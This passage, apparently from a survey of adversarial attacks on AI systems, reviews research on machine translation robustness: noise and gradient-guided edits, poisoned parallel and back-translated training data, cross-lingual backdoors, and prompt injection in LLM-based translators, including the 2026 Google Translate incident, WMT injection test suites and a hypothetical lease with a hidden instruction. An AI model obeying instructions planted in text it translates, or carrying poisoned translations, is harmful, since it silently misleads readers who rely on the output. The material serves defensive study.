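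Character edits, such as random swaps and typos, were the exception. They lowered the translation's chrF similarity by 0.25 more than the source's, compared with 0.13 for gradient-guided word replacements. The gap was at most 0.06 for either method on a measure designed to compare meaning. Burnyshev and colleagues therefore have good evidence that it is hard to make these systems translate badly in general, but less evidence about attacks that aim at one important word, which can leave the rest of the translation unchanged.

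*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) repeated the noise tests with newer systems. It compared OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one language pair, with NLLB, which covers 202 languages, and two large language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. Peters and Martins added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that compares each translation with the clean source and a human translation. The table gives the results for English to German. The last four columns show how many points each system would lose, by estimate, if every word contained an error.

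| System | COMET, clean text | Letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 74.1 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 3.7 | 26.2 |
| Tower | 88.2 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

On clean text, GPT-3.5 was only about four points better than OPUS. With two letters swapped in every word, it lost four points and OPUS lost 74. The developers of the open systems had not used any technique specifically designed to make them robust. (OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-3.5.)

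Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement. In English-to-French translation, swapped letters hurt M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did much better. Peters and Martins leave the cause open. The improvement was also uneven, since GPT-3.5 lost 21 points on Korean with swapped letters.

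The larger models also did better on Reddit posts, though by a smaller margin, because people misspell only about 2% of the words there. Correcting the spelling first raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words had errors, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, it made every system's translations worse.

When noise did cause errors, some of the better systems still wrote fluent sentences. In the French-to-English test with swapped letters, GPT-3.5 and NLLB produced natural English even as translation quality fell. Readers are less likely to notice a mistake in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one.

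### Random errors and chosen errors

A noise test measures the average loss over random edits, while an attacker looks for the worst permitted one:

$$\text{noise test: }\;\mathbb E_{\hat x\in E(x)}\big[J(\hat x,y)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{attack: }\;\max_{\hat x\in E(x)}J(\hat x,y)$$

where $E(x)$ is the set of permitted edits to sentence $x$. Suppose that three of the 1,500 single-letter replacements in a sentence reverse the meaning of its translation. A random typo has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so. If every sentence in a test of 1,000 is like this and each contains one typo, about two translations will be reversed, which hardly changes the average score. An attacker who can check all 1,500 replacements will find one that works every time.

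The gap between tolerating ordinary noise and tolerating calculated edits can be large. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a German system whose training text included shuffled letters, keyboard typos and real mistakes. It scored between 27.8 and 29.8 BLEU on each kind of noise. When they changed every word with a gradient-guided edit, it scored 6.1, hardly better than the 5.5 of a system with no special training, though the test was harder because the text already contained noise. Training on calculated edits raised the score to 26.5 without lowering the score on clean text, but it took three times as long, and the system still failed on fully shuffled words. Whisper, the speech recogniser, likewise tolerated loud random noise but failed with much fainter calculated noise.

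Peters and Martins tested only random errors. Their results are encouraging for people who make typing mistakes, but don't show how GPT-3.5 would respond to edits chosen to cause mistranslations. An attacker can't calculate a gradient for such a model directly, and copying it might be harder than copying a small translator. A language model may also follow instructions in the source text, so an attacker could disrupt a translation without misspelling anything.

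Machine translation systems have become good enough that researchers now use similar searches to make tests harder. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) starts with a real English text and a model that predicts, from the source alone, how well systems will translate it. The method uses that model's gradient to suggest replacement words, keeps the most promising versions and repeats the process on them. A second model rewards correct grammar, because otherwise the search produces nonsense.

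The researchers translated the altered texts into five languages with three systems. The average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82 for the optimised ones. Paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88, and asking a language model to replace two words with harder ones lowered it to 0.86. People found the optimised texts somewhat less natural than those from the simpler methods, but still reasonably grammatical.

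These texts are not adversarial examples by Michel's criterion, because the search can change the meaning. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into one about an odd old man insulting someone at a market. This doesn't matter for a benchmark, since the quality score requires no human translation and is calculated for each new text on its own. But Kalikman and colleagues made text harder for three machine translators without using the weights or answers of any of them, and an attacker could try the same with a model that predicts difficulty. The attacker would have to keep the original meaning, which would rule out many of the replacements that made these texts hard.

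## Poisoned training text for translation systems

An attacker may be able to alter the text that a translation system learns from, even if they can't alter the sentences users want translated. If enough of that text mistranslates a person's name, the system will mistranslate ordinary sentences about that person for every user.

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Official translations supply some pairs, but developers get far more from the web. For German and English, one release of the European Parliament's proceedings contained 1.8 million pairs, while ParaCrawl, a collection gathered from websites, contained 58.8 million. Mining software finds pages that seem to be translations of each other, matches their sentences and discards pairs that score badly on a quality filter. Anyone who publishes a website in two languages can therefore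 contribute training text.

Developers also use back-translation to train on text in a single language, which is much more plentiful. Some services invite users to suggest better translations.

### Planted sentence pairs

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) first tested whether false translation pairs could get past the mining software. They took genuine German-English pairs about helping refugees and replaced "help" with "stop" only in the English. They inserted these pairs into copies of 48 bilingual news articles from the UN Refugee Agency. Then they ran Bitextor, the software behind ParaCrawl, with a strict quality filter.

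The software accepted 35.2% of the false pairs, compared with 42.3% of the correct pairs they were based on. Sentences of 20 to 30 words were accepted most often, at 47.9%. The filter looks for poor translations, and a good translation with one wrong word still resembles a good one. The team assumed, but did not test, that a web crawler would find such pages.

The researchers then trained German-to-English systems on about 197,000 pairs from transcribed talks, plus the planted pairs. One attack made the systems translate "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". When the data contained no correct translations of the word, 32 planted pairs (0.016% of the total) produced the false translation at least 65% of the time. The same number was generally enough for attacks that added a malicious web address after an organisation's name or the word "fraud" before a person's.

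Many developers start from an existing system and fine-tune it on their own data. Xu and colleagues did this with the winning German-to-English system from a 2019 translation competition. With 32 planted pairs in the fine-tuning data, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time. In a smaller test, they poisoned the original training data instead, then fine-tuned the system on clean text with correct examples of the phrase. The false translation then appeared at most 3% of the time on average. Fine-tuning largely overwrites what a system learned earlier about a phrase, whether that was right or wrong.

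### Why common phrases resist

A large training set may already translate a common phrase correctly thousands of times. Suppose it contains $n_c$ correct examples and $n_p$ planted ones, and the system takes nothing else into account. The best fit to the data then gives the false translation a probability of

$$P(\text{false})=\frac{n_p}{n_c+n_p}$$

Thirty-two planted examples make up 100% of the examples when there are no correct ones, but only 0.5% when there are 6,356 correct ones. At 0.5%, a system that picks the most likely translation would almost never choose the false one.

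Xu and colleagues tested poisoning on the common word "immigrant" by training the competition-winning system from scratch on 29.6 million sentence pairs, which included 6,356 correct translations of the word.

| Planted pairs | Share of the phrase's examples | False translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
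| 4,096 | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The attack needed far more pairs than before, although 2,048 is only 0.007% of the training data. It did better than the simple formula predicts, since the system produced the false translation about half the time with a quarter of the examples. One possible reason is that the planted sentences came from the same collections as the test sentences, so the word appeared in familiar contexts during testing. The BLEU score hardly changed, so a routine quality check would not reveal the attack.

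If the filter passed 47.9% of the false pairs, an attacker would need to publish about 4,300 to get 2,048 accepted. By contrast, the 250 documents in the language-model experiment by Souly and colleagues did not have to outweigh any correct examples.

### Text in a single language

A developer building a German-to-English system may have plenty of English news with no German version. In back-translation, a second system translates this English into German, and the developer trains the new system on the resulting pairs. The German may be clumsy, but people wrote the English, so the new system learns to produce natural English.

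Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by publishing English text alone. Take a sentence that calls Albert Einstein "dopey". If the second system translates the insult into German, the pair is accurate and harmless. If it leaves the insult out, the pair teaches the new system to add it:

$$\text{insult translated: }\; o^s+e^s\to o^t+e^t\qquad\quad\text{insult dropped: }\; e^s\to o^t+e^t$$

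Here $e$ is the name and $o$ is the insult, and $s$ and $t$ mark German and English. Such omissions are common. In one example, two commercial services dropped an insult before Einstein's name in five of six translations.

In the simplest attack, the attacker adds the unwanted word to many English sentences and hopes that some of the translations omit it. In a more careful version, which the team calls smuggling, the attacker translates the sentences in advance and keeps only those whose translations omit the word. A language model then writes more sentences around the same wording. The table shows the results of adding 1,024 sentences to about 200,000 genuine pairs and 200,000 English sentences.

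| False translation | Sentences that lost the word in the simple attack | Success, simple attack | Success, smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey" Albert Einstein | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman" Van Gogh | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome" cigarette | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat" earth | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The simple attack often worked even though few sentences lost the word, because the system also learns which English words usually occur together. Enough examples of "dopey Albert Einstein" in the training text may therefore lead it to produce the phrase. "Flat" and "earth" were already common in the training text, so this effect was weaker, and the attacker needed sentences that had lost the word.

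The difference was greater in a system trained on five million pairs and five million English sentences. With 1,024 sentences, the simple attack had a success rate of 0.7%, while smuggling remained effective. The attacker doesn't need the developer's back-translation system, since selecting sentences with Google Translate worked nearly as well.

### Poison that spreads between languages

Some systems translate between many languages with one set of weights, so false examples in one language pair can affect another. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues planted 1,024 false examples in Malay–Javanese text to attack translation into English from Indonesian, which shares many words with Malay. They did not alter the Indonesian–English text, but the attack produced an unwanted word in 13% to 20% of the test translations.

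False translation pairs planted in Tamil–Javanese training text also affected other translations from Tamil, but not translations from English into Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so its words don't occur in the other languages' text. The system covered only six languages, and Javanese stood in for languages with even less text. Attackers may prefer languages with little text because few developers can read them or have good software to check them.

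### When "sad" became "happy"

In June 2019, during violent political unrest in Hong Kong, users noticed that Google Translate replaced "sad" with "happy" when translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. The news agency AFP got the same result on the morning of 14 June. An hour later the translation was correct, according to Rappler.

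Google Translate let users suggest translations, and many people suspected that someone had abused this feature. Taiwan News reports that most of the more than 60 people who commented on translation errors blamed Google's reliance on volunteers. The newspaper also raised the possibility that the Chinese government was involved, but the comments are only suspicions.

Google answered in its help forum, under the question *Is Google a mouth piece for China?* (2019), that the system relies on patterns in millions of existing translations and could therefore make "unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive". That could well be the whole explanation, because people probably write "happy to see" more often than "sad to see". But if Google trained on planted suggestions, they would be part of those patterns too. Nobody has established whether anyone submitted a false suggestion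 for this sentence, or whether suggestions affected its translation at all.

Other errors from the time could have been accidental. Taiwan News found that "Down with the 50-cent Party", which refers to paid pro-China commenters, became "Party with 50 cents", apparently through ordinary confusion over the word "party". A better test would have been to replace "Hong Kong" with other place names in the original sentence. If "sad" had still become "happy", false suggestions about Hong Kong would have been an unlikely cause. Outsiders could no longer run this test once Google corrected the translation, but Google could have searched its records for the suggestion.

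### Language models that look up translations

Language models can translate with the help of retrieved material, such as an explanation of an idiom. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models translate when the retrieved explanation is wrong. The paper studies retrieval errors rather than attacks, but one of its test conditions resembles text an attacker might plant.

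The team used 200 examples in each of ten translation directions. For a Finnish idiom that means "down the drain", the correct hint gave that meaning and an opposite one said "to good use". Another language model scored from 0 to 3 how well each translation preserved the idiom's meaning. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B, which can translate with or without writing out its reasoning first:

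| Hint | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Opposite | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Reasoning made the model more vulnerable to an opposite hint. Its written reasoning often contradicted the hint, but the final translation followed the hint. In a test on a related model, the model's confidence rose as its translations of the idioms got worse, so an operator can't rely on low confidence to catch such errors.

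Sun and colleagues then trained a model on examples that paired opposite hints with correct translations. The model became less dependent on hints in general, including correct ones. For French idioms, its score rose from 0.7 to 1.8 with an opposite hint but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 with a correct one. For Hindi, it rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with an opposite hint and fell from 2.1 to 1.7 with a correct one.

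The researchers gave the hints directly to the models, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could get a false hint retrieved. No one appears to have published a poisoning test of this kind of translator in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where reasoning had mixed effects. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a reasoning model resisted four existing attacks better than an ordinary model did, but an attack designed for reasoning models succeeded against it 61% of the time, compared with 56% against the ordinary model.

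*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that several open models often repeated planted answers, while GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer. Declining is a less practical defence for a translation system, because users expect a translation of every sentence.

It is also unclear whether poison would spread between languages in these models as it did in the multilingual translator. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in GPT-4o that spread from one or two poisoned languages to more than ten others. But in the models tested in the paper, poisoned English or Chinese instructions had little effect in other languages.

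### Filtering and provenance checks

Ordinary quality filters are a weak defence against text that an attacker has designed to look like a good translation. In the Malay–Javanese experiment, Wang and colleagues discarded the 20% of sentence pairs that scored lowest on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. This removed at most 9% of the planted pairs, a smaller share than of the genuine ones. A check for the wrong language caught about half the planted pairs when these were whole sentences in other languages, but little or no more than the expected 20% or so when the attacker had altered single words.

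A filter could instead check whether every word in the translation has a counterpart in the source. In the planted pairs about immigrants, nothing in the German corresponds to "illegal". A defence published in 2022 combines this kind of check with a language model that looks for unusual matches. The defence needs a good language model, which many smaller languages lack, and a strict version would probably also reject accurate but free translations.

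Developers can also add verified examples of phrases that attackers are likely to target, such as politicians' names. By the formula above, 1,000 correct examples would reduce the weight of 32 false ones to about 3%. But developers have to guess the targets, and people have to check the examples. Against poisoned single-language text, Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to trusted sentence pairs. This gave partial protection but lowered the system's BLEU score by more than two points. When they repeated the trusted pairs eight times, smuggling still succeeded 43% of the time in the larger system.

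Provenance checks assess a text by its origin instead of its wording. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists them among the defences for collections that language models search, and developers could also apply them to training text. If an attacker spread 2,048 false pairs over 20 websites and the developer accepted at most ten examples of any phrase from each site, only 200 pairs would get in. In Xu's large system, even 512 had almost no effect on the common phrase. For a rare name, however, four websites could supply 40 pairs, more than the 32 that were enough in the smaller system.

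Such a limit would also remove genuine text, which would harm translation most in languages with few websites. Even without a limit, a record of sources would help after an attack. If a user reported a false translation, the developer could find the sites that supplied it, remove all text from them and retrain the system.

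## Google Translate and translators that obey the text

In early February 2026, a Tumblr user called Argumate posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. The text to translate was a question in Chinese, followed by an English instruction to answer it. Google Translate translated the question into English but replaced the instruction with an answer. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered "Yes".

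Two months earlier, Google had started to move the service to its Gemini models. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced on 12 December that Gemini would handle text between English and nearly 20 other languages, starting in the United States and India. Google wanted to translate idioms such as "stealing my thunder" by their meaning instead of word for word. The change also exposed the service to prompt injection, the same weakness that lets an attacker control an assistant through an email.

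### What other users could reproduce

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports a replication of Argumate's tests on 7 February, using Firefox on Windows, a Google account and a connection routed through Chicago. All the tests gave the same result as Argumate's except one about Google's founders, which produced a refusal. The question about consciousness got an answer roughly half the time.

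The trick worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. It failed if the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or on the same line as the question. Rewording the English instruction also made it fail, and the author had no good explanation for that.

One reader of the post got answers only after switching on automatic language detection, and another got none on 10 February with or without it. A third got an answer in desktop Firefox, but Google Translate returned the instruction unchanged when the browser identified itself as a phone.

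The limited rollout probably explains some of these failed replications. hi-tech.ua's *Google Translate has a chatbot mode powered by artificial intelligence* reports that the behaviour could appear after a user switched to an American internet address. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), it occurred only in the new "Advanced" mode, and users could avoid it by switching back to "Classic" mode. Google may also have been trying different models on different users, so a failed replication doesn't show that Google had fixed the problem.

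Google had not commented by 9 February, and it does not appear to have announced a fix since. The LessWrong poster did not report the flaw, because Google excludes prompt injection from its rewards for finding faults in its AI products.

The answers are poor evidence about the model itself. Its answers about its job varied between teacher and translator, and its description of its hair had an unfilled placeholder for the colour. It was apparently generating a plausible reply to each question, which is also the most likely explanation for its claim to be conscious. It also claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro, but The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* considers this unreliable and notes that Google has not said which model it uses.

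### Why a dedicated translator does not answer

Developers train a dedicated translator only on translated sentence pairs, looking for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is a source sentence and $y$ its translation. If $x$ is a question, $y$ is the same question in the other language. If $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is that instruction, translated. The model sees practically no examples in which the right output is an answer, so it has no reason to learn to give one. It can still mistranslate the question badly.

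A general language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including many pages where an answer follows a question, and then learns to follow instructions. The operator has to ask it in words for a translation. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026) contrasts this with dedicated translators, which receive tags for the two languages, much as Whisper receives a token that selects transcription or translation. A source text can contain a request that resembles the operator's, but it can't easily imitate a tag.

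One way to picture what goes wrong is to treat the model's output as a mixture of the tasks it might be doing:

$$p(y\mid s,x)=\sum_k P(k\mid s,x)\;p(y\mid k,s,x)$$

Here $s$ is the operator's request, $x$ the source text and $k$ a possible task, such as translating or answering. Suppose that, given an ordinary question, the model has a 98% chance of translating it and a 2% chance of answering it, or odds of 49 to 1. If an added instruction is 49 times as likely to appear in text followed by an answer as in text followed by a translation, the odds become even, and the model answers half the time. A language model doesn't calculate these probabilities explicitly, but the example shows how an instruction can overcome a strong tendency to translate without removing it. Fine-tuning on translations raises the initial odds of translating but doesn't remove the model's ability to answer.

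### Larger models and the pull of the question

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested this weakness almost two years before the incident. They translated 817 factual questions from English into German, French, Romanian and Russian, using a dedicated translator because it had no tendency to answer questions. They then put an instruction before each question telling the system to answer it instead of translating it, and tested six families of models with between 61 million and 175 billion parameters.

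BLEU was a bad measure of success. For a question about which films Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation scored 23, while a sentence that answered the question instead of translating it scored 39 because it shared more wording with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. This measure is crude because a model that copies the question without translating it also passes, and Llama 2 often did so when translating from English without an example to follow.

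Larger models generally translated better without the added instruction, but including it sometimes reversed the trend. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI families, translated from English into German or French, their scores peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then fell sharply. Larger models are better at interpreting the request to translate, but they are also better at interpreting the competing instruction and can answer more questions. Two later models, the same size as the largest of these, did well again, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them on computer code and further instructions. Llama 2 also got worse with size when translating into English, but one example of a correct translation in the prompt prevented this.

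The language of the text mattered too. The table gives the average share of outputs that ended in a question mark.

| Direction | Question alone | Question after an instruction to answer |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Models failed more often when the source was in English, even with no attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best. The averages somewhat distort the difference because two of the six families translated only from English, but the researchers found the same pattern throughout. Google Translate was also especially sensitive to English instructions, but it obeyed them only when translating *into* English, so the early experiments did not predict exactly where it would fail.

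These models are now old, and the study used only one form of attack. Its results are good evidence that a larger model isn't automatically a safer translator, but we can't infer much from them about how size affects current models.

### The test at the 2024 translation competition

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which research teams and companies translate the same texts, and outside researchers can add tests of particular weaknesses. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, added a test of five attacks in all of that year's language pairs.

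One was the direct instruction from their earlier study. Another contained a finished translation followed by a new task, so that the model might treat the operator's request as already complete. A third added an example question and its answer. The remaining two put these task switches into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

The researchers combined several measures, including the question mark, the language of the output and whether the output was closer to a correct translation or to a list of known answers. They also had a version of GPT-4 label each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives those labels for four of the six conditions, with translations before the slash and answers after it.

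| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Task switch | Task switch in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% / 6% | 48% / 46% | 44% / 39% | 67% / 13% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 93% / 6% | 65% / 26% | 52% / 31% | 76% / 10% |
| Other or unknown designs | 62% / 6% | 40% / 22% | 18% / 30% | 25% / 13% |
| Commercial online services | 91% / 7% | 76% / 14% | 49% / 32% | 78% / 6% |

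Even without an attack, GPT-4 labelled about 6% of outputs as answers, so some of these labels are probably mistakes. Allowing for that, general models answered roughly 40% of the questions after a direct instruction, while online services answered about 7%. The online services lost this advantage with the task switch and answered about as often as fine-tuned models.

The third row seems to contradict the claim that dedicated translators don't answer questions, but it can't settle the matter. That group included systems with undisclosed designs, and GPT-4 rejected 38% of its output even when there was no attack. Because GPT-4 has to choose a label, it may mistake a garbled translation of a question for an answer. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that GPT-4 made mistakes and that they had no people check the outputs.

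Systems that translated better in general were somewhat harder to attack, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation in how vulnerable they were. When translating from Czech into Ukrainian and from Japanese into Chinese, online services answered a direct instruction 17 percentage points more often if it was in English rather than the source language, while general models answered it 23 points less often.

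The competition allowed only single-line texts, so this suite could not have included the trick that worked on Google Translate in 2026, which needed a line break. The four online services were also anonymous. If they resisted the direct instruction because they still ran dedicated translators, any of them could have lost that protection by changing models.

The test does not seem to have become a regular part of the competition. The test suites in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (Haddow, Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) cover gender, legal language, online posts, terminology, sport and difficult English–Russian constructions, but not prompt injection. The 2026 rules let the designer of a suite attach a different prompt to each text, which would make injection easier to study, but they do not mention an injection suite (WMT, 2026).

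### When the author is the attacker

Most of what people did with Google Translate in February harmed nobody, because they typed the instruction themselves and knew that the reply was not a translation. The Decoder reports a more serious use, in which someone got the service to write instructions for making drugs and malware. This got around Google's restrictions on its models but did not deceive the user.

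The danger is greater with indirect injection, when one person writes the text and another relies on the translation. Suppose a tenant who can't read Polish pastes a Polish lease into a translator. The lease requires three months' notice, but the landlord has added an instruction, in tiny pale print, for translation software to give a shorter period. A dedicated translator would translate the instruction too, and the tenant would see it. A language model that followed the instruction would leave it out and write "one month" in a fluent, normal-looking clause. The tenant would then sign the lease and discover the real notice period only when trying to leave.

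The attack that hid a sentence behind one carefully chosen word has a similar effect, but that attacker needs the translator's weights to find the word, while this landlord only has to write a sentence. However, the landlord's sentence stays in the lease, where anyone who reads Polish can find it. If the translator obeyed only half the time, as Google's did with one question, there would also be an even chance of the trick appearing in the translation.

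No one has shown that a planted instruction can make Google Translate change the meaning of other sentences. In the published examples, it translated a question correctly and then added an answer. The LessWrong tests also did not cover whole documents or web pages, where a planted instruction could affect everyone who uses the translation.

### Possible repairs

Developers can fine-tune a model on texts that contain instructions, paired with translations that faithfully include them. The competition results suggest that ordinary translation training already helps, since after a direct instruction the fine-tuned models answered little more than half as often as the general ones. Such training may also make a model less responsive to its user. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Tower, a model specialised in translation, largely ignored written guidelines on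 how to translate informal posts.

Users increasingly want a translator to follow such guidelines. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the main competition would now include instructions on how to translate. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes an entry trained to follow requests for a formal style or particular terms. Such a model has to obey the user's request for a polite tone but translate, rather than obey, a similar request inside the text, which is harder than obeying neither.

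Operators can help the model by marking where the source text begins and ends. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a translation prompt that puts the source between tags and tells the model to treat it strictly as text to translate. This takes almost no effort but, like the markers in an email assistant's input, only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the text. The paper used the prompt to prepare translated test material and did not measure how well it stops injections.

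An operator can also check the length of the output. If a question has eight words and the instruction after it has twelve, a faithful translation might have about 20 words, while one that replaces the instruction with "yes" has nine. A program that flags anything under 70% of the expected length would catch the nine-word output, but it would miss the altered lease, in which only one number changed.

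Catching that requires comparing the meaning of the translation with the source, clause by clause. A language model can do this. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) uses one to mark changes of meaning and omissions as major errors and to flag any output that isn't a translation. But the checker has to read the source text, so the landlord could address that line to the checker too.

A dedicated translator is a safer basis for comparison because it would translate the planted line. The operator could run both systems and, whenever they differ on a number, a negation or a whole sentence, warn the user or show the older system's version. Using only the older system, as Google's Classic mode allows, is simpler, but it handles idioms less well. Peters and Martins also found that small dedicated translators lose far more quality on misspelt text. These weaknesses make the comparison less reliable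 too. A literal and a natural translation of "stealing my thunder" may share few words, so a strict check would raise many false alarms on the sentences Google introduced Gemini to handle.

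## Why these systems are harder to defend than image classifiers

The ten cases differ greatly in what an attack costs and who could carry one out.

| Case | Who attacks, and what they control | Access needed | Cost | Use outside research | Best defence and its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users in recommenders | Sellers and their rivals, through false ratings, reviews or visits | Accounts, or just page visits | 25 accounts in one test; about $10 a month to disguise visits in another | Yes, fake reviews | Voting among many recommenders; less accurate recommendations |
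| TikTok in Romania | Supporters and sellers of fake engagement, through likes, comments and paid videos | Ordinary accounts | About €78 per 20,000 followers for influencers | Yes, but the effect on votes is unknown | Removing fake accounts; misses organised volunteers |
| Misled chatbots | Users and website owners, through messages and pages | None beyond the public web | One page on an invented topic | Yes, against Tay; the Pravda network's aims are disputed | Warnings when sources are few; less definite answers |
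| Instructions in messages | Strangers, through emails and invitations | The victim's address | One message | Planted text, but no confirmed theft | Separating planning from reading (CaMeL); fewer completed tasks |
| Product recommendations | Sellers, through listings, links and photographs | Their own listing or website | Free software for the links | Yes, by 31 companies; effect unmeasured | Asking before saving a memory; a small inconvenience, and no help with rankings |
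| Altered recordings | Whoever supplies the file | Usually the model's weights | About 25 minutes of computing for a chosen sentence on Whisper medium | None reported | A second recogniser; twice the computing |
| Unnoticed voice commands | Someone in range, or whoever supplies a recording | Equipment nearby, or the weights of a related model | A weak laser, or 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics processors | Only an audible advertisement | Better microphones, which help only new devices; monitoring attention, which needs access to the model |
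| Altered sentences | The author of the source text | The translator's weights or a copy | As little as $10 for data to train a copy, plus computing | None reported | Training on calculated edits; three times the training time |
| Poisoned translation data | Website owners, through published text | Pages that a crawler finds | 32 sentence pairs for a rare phrase, thousands for a common one | None confirmed | Limits per website; loses genuine text |
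| Translators that obey the text | The author of the source text | A text that someone translates | One sentence | Users did it themselves; no known deceived reader | Comparison with an older translator; false alarms on idioms |

In seven of the ten cases, an attacker needs only what any member of the public can get, such as an account, a website or an email address. Almost all documented use of these attacks falls within those seven cases. Nobody has documented a victim of the attacks that require a model's weights, although a victim might not notice such an attack.

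### The state of image defences

Image classifiers are not secure either. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, tests them on small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The noise added to the panda was about an eighth of that limit.

In April 2026, the leading classifier labelled 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack. An attacker could therefore make it mislabel about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right. An ordinary classifier scored 94.78% on unaltered photographs and 0% under attack. The best-known defence of 2018 scored 44.04% under attack, so defences have improved, but the leading classifier dates from 2024 and needed 300 million extra synthetic images for training. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best score under attack on RobustBench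 is 42.66%.

Researchers at least agree on how to measure the robustness of image classifiers, although that measure can overestimate it. One classifier scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have ranked it first, but a better-suited attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

A real attacker might do things that a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel doesn't cover, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the limit as a minimum requirement that lets researchers compare defences. They argue that the corresponding problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

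### Changes with no agreed size

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes works because every picture within it still shows the same thing. Limiting the number of edits to a sentence doesn't guarantee that it keeps its meaning, since one edit can reverse it. Michel and colleagues' criterion, that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source, is a better test, but their automatic score was wrong for some sentences.

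Researchers have no good measure of what listeners notice, although sound has an agreed unit, the decibel. *SoK* points out that a recording can sound jarring even when its disturbance is small by the measure borrowed from images. Listening tests help, but they don't account for differences in age, first language and audio equipment.

For recommenders, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, adapt the definition used for images. In slightly altered notation, a recommender is robust if

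$$\big|f_{D^+}(D^-)-f_{D^++\Delta}(D^-)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all}\quad\|\Delta\|\le\delta$$

$f_{D^+}(D^-)$ is the performance of a model trained on data $D^+$ and tested on data $D^-$, and $\Delta$ is the attacker's change to the training data. The formula doesn't specify whether to count $\Delta$ in accounts, ratings or clicks. It also measures overall performance, which an attack on one product hardly affects. Lam and Riedl's successful attacks, for example, barely changed the average prediction error. Still, a limit on the number of false accounts is workable, and the certified recommender PORE bases its guarantee on one.

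The size of a change matters much less when an attacker hides an instruction in an email than when they alter an image. Image researchers had to limit the change because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. An assistant should never send a user's emails to a stranger, whatever it reads, so the attacker can write anything.

Words also can't change by small amounts, and even a typing error can alter much of a translation model's input. Peters and Martins found that with one keyboard typo in every English word, a small translation model split each word into an average of 2.71 pieces, up from 1.25. Defences that assume a small change on the page makes only a small change to the model's input are therefore poorly suited to text.

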